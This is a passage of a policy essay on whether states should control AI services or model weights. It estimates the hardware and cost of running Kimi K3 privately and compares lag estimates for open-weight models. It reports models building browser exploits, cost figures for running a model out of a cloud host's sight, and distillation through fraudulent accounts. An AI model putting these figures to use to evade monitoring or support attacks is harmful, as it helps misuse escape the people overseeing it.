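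A state can oversee users who stay with hosted services, and some of them may be dangerous. But it can't watch users it has shut out, so a state that mainly wants oversight should leave the hosted service open and require the host to monitor it.

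## The view that neither kind of control should carry the burden

Some writers think the choice between controlling services and controlling weights is the wrong question, because neither can prevent most of the harm. Some of them think restrictions push people towards less visible services, since people who lose access to a hosted service may move to one that nobody monitors, or download a model and run it themselves. Some think defenders need the same models as attackers. Others think a dangerous capability will spread whatever a state does, so controls are only as useful as the preparations people make before it spreads. Most of these writers would still keep some controls.

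### Displacement

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects restrictions to backfire when a state offers no supervised alternative. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, predicts that people will use AI through informal channels, that poorer countries will depend more on foreign clouds, and that demand will move to providers outside Western regulation. He worries most about countries that can't train their own models. Research he cites found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips needed for advanced AI. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model may be the only one a government can run for itself.

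His evidence for displacement is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both findings show that people evade bans, but neither shows how many would leave a supervised service for an unsupervised one if a state restricted a model. Such figures are scarce because use of open-weight models is so decentralised that researchers struggle to track it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

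People also switch models without any state restriction. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* finds that Chinese models made up 61% of the open-weight choices in 2026 papers that used a single model family, and suggests that competition among developers may explain the growth of open-weight use. An estimate of how many users a restriction pushed to Chinese models would therefore have to exclude those who would have switched anyway.

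Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* applies the displacement argument to geopolitics. It predicts that stopping American developers from publishing weights would push users worldwide towards Chinese open models, which already account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over one year. That is plausible, but the shift would matter more for American influence than for safety, because someone who runs a Chinese model on their own machine is no harder to monitor than someone who runs an American one.

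In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics argues that export controls at best delay their targets. Stout cites a study of a 2007 American rule on exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies.

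Stout wants providers to police their APIs, and writes that the plausible control point is "neither the model weights nor the hardware that runs them". He favours providers because they can see account creation, payments and patterns of queries long before a regulator can. He partly agrees with those who think services still matter, although he trusts companies to act faster than legislators. His own example shows how hard this policing is, since Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

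### Defence

By 2 August, 235 companies had signed the industry letter of July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They make a broader case for open weights, much of it economic. A business can build on a capable model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task, keep its data to itself and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers to detect, simulate and respond to new threats. They ask the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

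The best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in, which it had to carry out with an open-weight model. The guardrails on the closed models it tried first treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). The case shows that safeguards can delay a defender in an emergency, but not that everyone needs the weights, because a provider could offer vetted investigators a less restricted service. Still, vetting takes time and tends to favour large organisations. Stout points out that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas cheap local models might check for phishing and review logs on that scale.

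Older security tools have a longer record. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Such organisations often lack the staff to install repairs, and a better model won't solve that shortage.

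The letter's signatories also favour rigorous testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they don't say what should happen to a model that fails a test. Testing is a form of control over weights only if a government can stop a failed model from being published. Otherwise the results may warn defenders, but the developer still decides whether to publish. A developer could try to make the weights safer before publishing them. Filtering harmful topics out of the training data looks promising, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, though technical safeguards for open-weight models remain immature overall.

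### Time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between two goals in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. One is controlling the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, and the other is controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The first model with that capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says that a high-end gaming chip can often do the same job within a couple of years.

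A state that tries to block a fixed capability forever must therefore watch more people and machines every year, with less success. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Running costs have fallen too, by more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024 for a system at the level of GPT-3.5, according to a Stanford estimate that Gomes cites.

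Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She suggests using it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, although she offers these as illustrations rather than expert advice. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread, as well as trying to limit that spread.

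Toner still supports keeping new capabilities private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, because this lengthens the buffer. On her account, the test of a suspension or a withheld release is what defenders finish before the capability spreads. A complete suspension may waste the buffer, because it takes the model away from the people who would use it to find and fix weaknesses. A state that wants to prepare should probably let trusted defenders keep their access.

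### Safeguards in hardware

Gomes would build safeguards into the chips that run AI models. He draws on the FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) design, which combines a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that checks and enforces rules on the chip's use. The hardware could also produce signed proofs, called attestations, without revealing the model. An attestation could show, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size.

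He proposes three initial rules. Chips would record every training run above a set amount of computing. The most capable models could run only on attested machines, to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would also have to confirm regularly that they comply, and would lose some capabilities if they failed to.

Tying a model to attested machines restricts how people can deploy it, although Gomes claims that these rules don't. Developers couldn't publish the weights for anyone to run, so the most capable models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. The rules are therefore another way to control weights, and they could be stricter than a licence because the chip itself would enforce them.

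Older chips limit what the scheme could achieve because they lack these features, will stay in use for years and could still run a model whose weights are already public. Existing systems for protected computing also rely mostly on general-purpose processors, which were about twelve times slower on average than graphics chips in tests Gomes cites. He acknowledges that governments could abuse hardware controls to shut down computing they dislike, and that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. He would therefore require several parties to approve any enforcement, open the records to independent audit and make the rules expire unless renewed. Toner is pessimistic about using such features to stop terrorists from misusing AI, but thinks they could help verify agreements between the United States and China.

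Congress is considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to establish where advanced chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The delay shows roughly how far away the chip can be. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would also accept inspections or sworn statements, and it would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill that would make each chip verify a licence to operate.

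Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. Nvidia has said it will make some overseas cloud providers verify the identity and location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Knowing where a chip is helps to catch smugglers, but it does not show which model the chip is running.

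### When defence is too slow

Preparation helps only if a defence exists and people can build it in time. Amodei worries that in biology the defence would come too late. He thinks an attacker might need only widely available materials, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how long a defence takes even in the best case. If he is right, giving defenders the same model would do little good, because they would still lack trials, factories and time.

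Kapoor and Narayanan respond that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and know-how, and that governments can already screen orders and track dangerous materials. Amodei's scenario assumes that the materials are easy to get, so the dispute depends partly on whether suppliers could recognise a dangerous order. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the repairs too difficult, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Her argument also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

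Governments may also fail to use the delay to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record on resilience "underwhelming". Preparation needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This explains the neglect, but it also weakens their case, since a country that gives up control and then fails to prepare has neither control nor resilience. They answer that control without preparation is fragile, because a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it. That seems right, but it supports funding preparation during the delay more than it supports giving up the delay.

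### Commercial interests

How a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia, which signed the letter, gains from every model that creates demand for its chips. Fireworks and Together AI, which also signed, host open models for customers, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power.

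Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Free rival models threaten its prices, and it was preparing to go public. But Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models, even though he says it would protect American AI companies from competition. OpenAI and Google signed despite selling mostly closed models, which suggests that business interests don't explain everything. Signing required little of them, though, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish weights.

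### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement among the three views comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

- How much hardware, money and skill does it take to run a copy of a dangerous model? The more it takes, the more a state can achieve through cloud companies and chip suppliers.
- How soon does an open-weight model match a closed one on the capability that worries the state? If it takes only weeks, neither a suspension nor secure weights can buy much time.
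- If hosts drop a model, how many of its users give up, and how many move to a host or a private copy that nobody monitors?
- Can defenders repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them? The answer may be yes for software and no for viruses.
- Do governments and companies actually prepare during a delay?

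## What it takes to run a copy

How much the holder of a copy still depends on companies that a state can regulate is mostly a matter of memory. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips that do the arithmetic, called accelerators or GPUs. People who own enough of this memory can run the model without anyone's cooperation. Everyone else has to rent machines, pay a host, accept a very slow model or use a smaller one.

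### The memory calculation

The weights take up this many bytes:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Using fewer bits for each parameter makes the file smaller but the numbers less precise. The machine also needs working memory for the context, which is the text the model is processing. This memory grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

In October 2026, China proposed 2 trillion parameters as one threshold for requiring an export licence, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model that size take 2 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 1,000 GB. The table shows how many accelerators it takes to hold the weights alone, for two common memory sizes.

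| Bits per parameter | Weights | Accelerators of 80 GB | Accelerators of 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 8 |
| 8 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 15 |
| 16 | 4,000 GB | 50 | 29 |

A server with eight 141 GB accelerators has 1,128 GB of memory. Storing the model's weights at 4 bits each leaves only 128 GB for the context and the software.

Real files are larger than the formula's estimate. For Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, the formula gives 1,400 GB, the size quoted in news reports, but the cloud company Hyperstack measured 1,561 GB on its own disks (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). K3's 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for every 32 parameters, and Moonshot kept some parts of the model, including the attention layers, at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis's inference dashboard. A 2-trillion-parameter model with the same proportions would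 take about 1,120 GB and almost fill the eight-accelerator server, so its owner would need a second server or accelerators with more memory.

The number of accelerators also has to suit the model's design. Hyperstack split each of K3's layers into equal slices, and K3's dimensions allow only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 slices. Twenty 80 GB accelerators could in theory hold the weights, but Hyperstack had to use 32.

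The context can also take a lot of memory. AMD (2026), which competes with Nvidia in accelerators, estimates that a million-token context, the longest K3 accepts, takes about 14.5 GB on each of a server's eight accelerators. Loading the weights and one such context leaves about 89 GB free on each accelerator. That is enough for at most six more contexts of that length, and the software also needs some of the space.

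### Total and active parameters

Most of K3's parameters belong to 896 groups called experts. The model uses only 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Because the next token may need different experts, the accelerators have to hold all 896. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory a model needs.

Speed depends more on the active parameters, because the hardware has to read them from memory for every token. AMD's breakdown of the file implies that each token needs roughly 140 GB of K3's weights. Eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators can read 64,000 GB a second, so a single user could get at most about 460 tokens a second. If every token needed the whole file, the limit would be about 41. Actual speeds are lower because the accelerators also have to do the arithmetic and exchange results.

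Small models also run faster when they use fewer of their parameters for each token. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) lists speeds for models that run on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. Qwen 3.6 27B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, produces about 30 to 40 tokens a second. A larger Qwen model, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, produces 100 to 120.

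ChinaTalk notes that laboratories short of computing power often choose this design. It reduces the computation needed to train and run a model, but anyone running a copy still needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

### The hardware for Kimi K3

vLLM, a widely used program for running models, supported K3 from the day Moonshot published the weights. The easiest way to run it is on one server with eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X accelerators, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Running it on Nvidia's B200s takes at least 16, because eight have 1,536 GB of memory, about 25 GB too little for the weights, according to the cloud company Spheron. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves about 743 GB free.

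vLLM nonetheless writes that K3 can "barely fit" on a B300 server, presumably because a useful service needs room for many users' contexts. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. The gap between eight and 64 is roughly the difference between getting K3 to answer and serving many people efficiently.

| Hardware | Accelerators | Result with K3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 server | 8 | The weights don't fit | Spheron |
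| One B300 or MI355X server | 8 | Runs | vLLM |
| Two H200 servers | 16 | Runs | vLLM's K3 recipe |
| Four H100 servers | 32 | 5.8 tokens a second for one user | Hyperstack |
| Part of a GB300 system | 16 | 118 tokens a second for one user, or 370 with drafting | vLLM |

In drafting, a small extra model proposes several tokens and K3 checks them all at once. The company Inferact trained such a model for K3 and published it on the same day as the weights, so people with a copy of K3 can use it too.

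### What compression costs

Compression rounds each parameter so that it takes fewer bits to store. Anyone with a copy of K3 would gain little from the usual 4-bit compression, because most of the file is already in that form. According to the model card, Moonshot trained K3 to cope with the rounding, so its published benchmark scores presumably already reflect any loss of quality.

Compressing the weights further, to 2 bits per parameter, would shrink them to about 700 GB, which would fit on one H200 server instead of two. The research organisation Epoch AI warns that more extreme compression tends to reduce output quality significantly. Even at one bit per parameter, K3 would take 350 GB, about eleven times the memory of the best gaming card, so rounding alone can't make a model of this size small enough for a home computer.

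People can also keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. If the computer could read 300 GB a second from that memory, K3 would produce about two tokens a second, which is too slow to be useful for a programmer's daily work. But someone who wanted answers to a few dangerous questions could leave the machine running overnight, so slow hardware is a weaker barrier to some misuse than the recommended configurations suggest.

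### A person with a consumer card

In August 2025, Epoch measured how far models that fit on one gaming card trail the best models overall. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and then cost under $2,500. Epoch assumed 4-bit compression, a context of 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB for software, which limited models to about 40 billion parameters.

Epoch then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models small enough to run on a gaming card and another to the best scores overall, and calculated the average time between them. The gap was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broader test of knowledge and reasoning), and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (which combines several tests). For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, close to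 the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

On LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the gap was 12.4 months. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so Epoch thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than its test scores suggest. The LM Arena gap is consistent with that, although the ranking also has weaknesses.

The short context also overstates what the card can run. An answer of 20,000 tokens, which Epoch says reasoning models could already average in 2025, would need about 15 GB for the context instead of 6.6 GB. By the same formula, the largest model that fits would then have about 25 billion parameters. However, Epoch left out models that fit only with heavier compression or with part of their weights in ordinary memory. Including them would probably reduce the gap modestly.

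Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed no newer edition as of 26 November 2026. A more recent but weak source, the blog Intelligibberish, credits Qwen 3.6 27B in its May 2026 list with 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. That is a high score for a model that fits on an older gaming card when compressed, but it may come from an uncompressed version that the card couldn't hold.

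Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size trailed closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. That figure doesn't measure what someone with one gaming card can run. K3 has about 85 times as many parameters as the largest models in Epoch's consumer analysis, so that person gets no benefit from the biggest open releases until a developer builds a much smaller model with similar ability.

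### A group with one server

A group with money can rent the hardware instead of waiting. In July 2026, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of its H100 accelerators at $64 an hour, or $2 each. This was a "spot" price, which is low because the provider can take the machines back when other customers need them. At that rate, a month costs about $46,000. Downloading the weights took about 32 minutes, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack published every command, so a competent engineer wouldn't have to work out the method.

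With four requests at once, the cluster produced 14 tokens a second in total, at a cost of about $1,270 per million tokens. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for the same model through its API, plus a smaller charge for input. Newer equipment would do much better, because the H100 has no native hardware for K3's 4-bit format and ordinary Ethernet connected the four servers. Running more requests at once would also lower the cost per token. Still, a small group that rents machines to run K3 privately misses the savings a host makes by serving many customers together, which is one reason people with access to the weights still pay for a service.

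Slightly smaller models are much easier to run. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, needs about 640 GB and runs on one server of eight H200s or on four B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. Discoverer, a public supercomputing centre in Bulgaria, describes how to run the closely related K2.5 on the same kind of H200 server in *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*.

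A group that expects to use a model for years may prefer to buy a server rather than rent one. Sellers often quote prices for complete servers privately, so the purchase price is harder to find out than the rent. The buyer also needs a room with enough power and cooling, and someone to maintain the server.

### A company serving millions

One server can't support a large public service. The K3 page in vLLM's deployment guides recommends several servers for "real production traffic", and Nvidia's K3 guide includes a layout with 48 accelerators. A large company would repeat that layout many times.

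Hyperstack's cluster accepted at most 49 requests at once. By that crude measure, a service with 10,000 people waiting for answers at the same time would need more than 200 such clusters, or about 6,500 H100s. A service using newer accelerators in a better layout would need far fewer, but it would still occupy a large part of a data centre.

A company of this kind is also easy to find. K3's licence requires a separate agreement from hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. A group that runs K3 only for itself doesn't need this agreement.

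### Agents

Most of these figures are based on a person asking a question and reading the answer. An agent calls the model repeatedly during a long task and keeps much of its earlier work in context. vLLM describes agent workloads that span hundreds of thousands of tokens, up to a million. K3 adds to the load because it always reasons before it answers. When Hyperstack asked it to say in one sentence who it was, 109 of its 135 output tokens were reasoning.

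Hardware that can load a model may still be too small to run agents. Hyperstack advertises its cluster as having K3's full million-token context, but the log it published shows room for only 140,352 tokens across all requests. One agent with a long task could use all of that. On AMD's figures, an MI355X server could hold about 70 contexts of 100,000 tokens each, so a thousand agents with contexts of that size would fill about fifteen servers.

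The amount of work matters as well as the size of the context. In October 2026, Epoch researchers reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At Moonshot's API price for K3, $1,000 buys about 67 million output tokens. Hyperstack's cluster would need 55 days to produce that many at the speed it reached with four requests, while vLLM's faster system would need about two days for a single user. An agent also spends money on input, so a real $1,000 task would produce fewer tokens, but the difference between the machines would remain, and it matters a great deal to an attacker who has to finish before the update arrives.

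Agents may also make computing power harder to rent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Emberson and Sevilla that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of hardware to produce them. A shortage would probably hurt newcomers first, since cloud companies can reserve machines for their largest customers.

### Who still needs a cloud

Someone with a gaming graphics card can run a model that fits on it without using a cloud, and no order to a host or cloud company can stop them. To run K3 at a practical speed, they would need to rent cloud hardware. A short rental is affordable, but the cloud company can refuse the customer.

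A group that can buy a suitable server is in a stronger position than one that rents, because it depends on a supplier only when it gets the accelerators and can then run the model for years without anyone's permission. American export rules restrict some of these sales and, more recently, some rentals. An intelligence service that already has a data centre avoids both restrictions. For a company serving millions, it matters less whether the machines are rented, because a government with jurisdiction can give orders to the company directly.

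A company that rents out machines has less control over how people use a model than one that hosts the model itself. Hyperstack, a cloud company, requires an account and billing details, so it knows who is paying and which machines they use. But the customer's own software handles the prompts, and Hyperstack would have to inspect the rented machines to read them. It can cut off a customer for misuse, but it may never see the misuse.

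This dependence on the cloud decreases as the same ability becomes cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, through better hardware, more efficient methods and economic forces. If the Firefox attacks followed that trend, a year later each would cost $100 to $200. Control over rented machines is therefore most useful soon after a dangerous ability appears in a very large model, and against groups that can afford the rent but can't get their own server.

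## How soon comparable copies appear

A developer can keep its weights secure and still lose control over its model's capabilities, because another company may publish a different model that can do much the same things. The lag is the time from when a capability appears in a closed model to when it appears in an open-weight one. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to about eight.

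### The measurements of 2026

Most evaluators start with an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that performed as well on the same tasks, and measure the time between the two releases. The tasks vary between evaluators.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies a similar method to a newer model.

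The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, and a few simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Epoch also has a cyber index, which Barry applied to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The latest overall figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

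| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Closed model at the same level | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best since January 2026 | Overall ability | Various | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
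| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | The best of the time | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro alone lags closed models span nearly the whole range. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own benchmark results put it level with closed models that were two months old. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI found that V4 Pro matched a five-month-old model on short cyber tasks but fell short of a seven-month-old model on a long simulated attack. CAISI estimated an overall lag of eight months.

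The choice of tests probably explains most of this. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and included two that developers were unlikely to have trained on. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. A model can score higher on public tests because its developer tuned it for them, or because the questions accidentally ended up in its training data.

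*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts, which may run the model badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

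To combine its tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI weights the five fields equally, and different weights would produce a different lag.

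Small errors in a score can also shift the lag by months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when Moonshot released it in April 2026, but Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for the true value. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 and was eight months old by then, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 and was five months old. A two-point error could change which of them K2.6 appeared to match.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but Raschka puts it 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared since. Open models' lag is therefore smallest when measured on release day. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

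### Overall scores and single skills

A state worried about one dangerous skill needs to know the lag for that skill, which can be longer or shorter than the lag in overall scores.

An overall score can make an open model look closer to the best closed models than it is, as with Kimi K3. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But it was much further behind on ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The gap was smaller in a simulated company network, where K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack in one of ten attempts and the best closed models did so in six or seven. One success in ten may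 be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, although the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber, so the overall figure overstated its cyber lag. A model can also be further ahead in one cyber skill than its overall cyber score suggests. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber as a whole, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), compares its ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic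 has a commercial interest, so an independent repetition of this test would be valuable.

Open models seem to do worse on long attacks than on short tasks. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong on the surface while generalising less well. AISI is more cautious. It can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and it treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few.

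None of these measurements gives a lag for biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it checked only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. AISI says its cyber results support no conclusion about other skills.

A lag in days also doesn't measure how useful the open model is. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, a similar lag to K3's in July 2026. But according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

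### How much of the lag a suspension covers

Suppose a developer opens a service on day 0 and a comparable open-weight model appears on day 120, which is close to Epoch's average. For those 120 days, only the developer offers the capability. An 18-day suspension covers 15% of that period. A permanent suspension that begins on day 3 withholds the capability for at most 117 days, because people can then download the other model.

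| Lag | Share that an 18-day suspension covers | Most that a permanent suspension from day 3 can buy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (K3.1 Pro, overall) | 28% | 61 days |
| 120 days | 15% | 117 days |
| 240 days (V4 Pro, overall) | 7.5% | 237 days |

The percentage rises as the lag gets shorter, even though the suspension still lasts 18 days, so a high percentage isn't evidence that an order achieved much.

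The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The lag applies to the skill that worries the state, and past lags predict the next one. AISI warns that its figure does not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.
- People can run the open-weight model as soon as it appears. Someone with one gaming card would have to wait for a smaller model.
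- Nobody steals or leaks the closed model's weights, and the suspension shuts out everyone it is supposed to.
- No other company offers a comparable closed service. This was plainly false in early 2026. Between 5 February and 5 March, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released four models with ECI scores between 155.3 and 156.6, so an order against one company would have left customers with near equivalents.
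- The open-weight model appears on day 120 whether or not the state suspends the service.

The first assumption is weaker than it looks, because a lag can only be measured for a level that open models have already reached. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. The 3.4-month lag didn't show how long open models would take to reach that score, and the newest model is usually the one a state wants to suspend.

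AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. The later model may also be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost AISI $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2 would have cost $6.12 at Z.ai's advertised prices.

### Distillation

The last assumption fails if the developer of the open-weight model trains it on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation. The developer gets worked solutions that it would otherwise have to buy from experts or find by trial and error. It can begin distillation on the day the service opens, so the lag may be shorter even if the closed model's weights are perfectly secure.

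Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. An ordinary programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so a provider has to look for patterns across many accounts. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion, far fewer than the trillions on which large models first train. The answers would therefore be most useful later, when a model that already knows the language learns to carry out tasks.

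In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The article doesn't give his evidence or the number of queries. It suggests that this kind of training, called distillation, would explain why K3 was good at general tasks but poor at cyberattacks, since Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests and anyone distilling its model would have collected few answers to them.

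Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The timing is another reason for doubt. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became available around 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is very little time to collect outputs, train on them and test the result, so Fable more likely improved a nearly finished K3 than supplied most of its ability. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, which, if true, could explain some of K3's strength without distillation.

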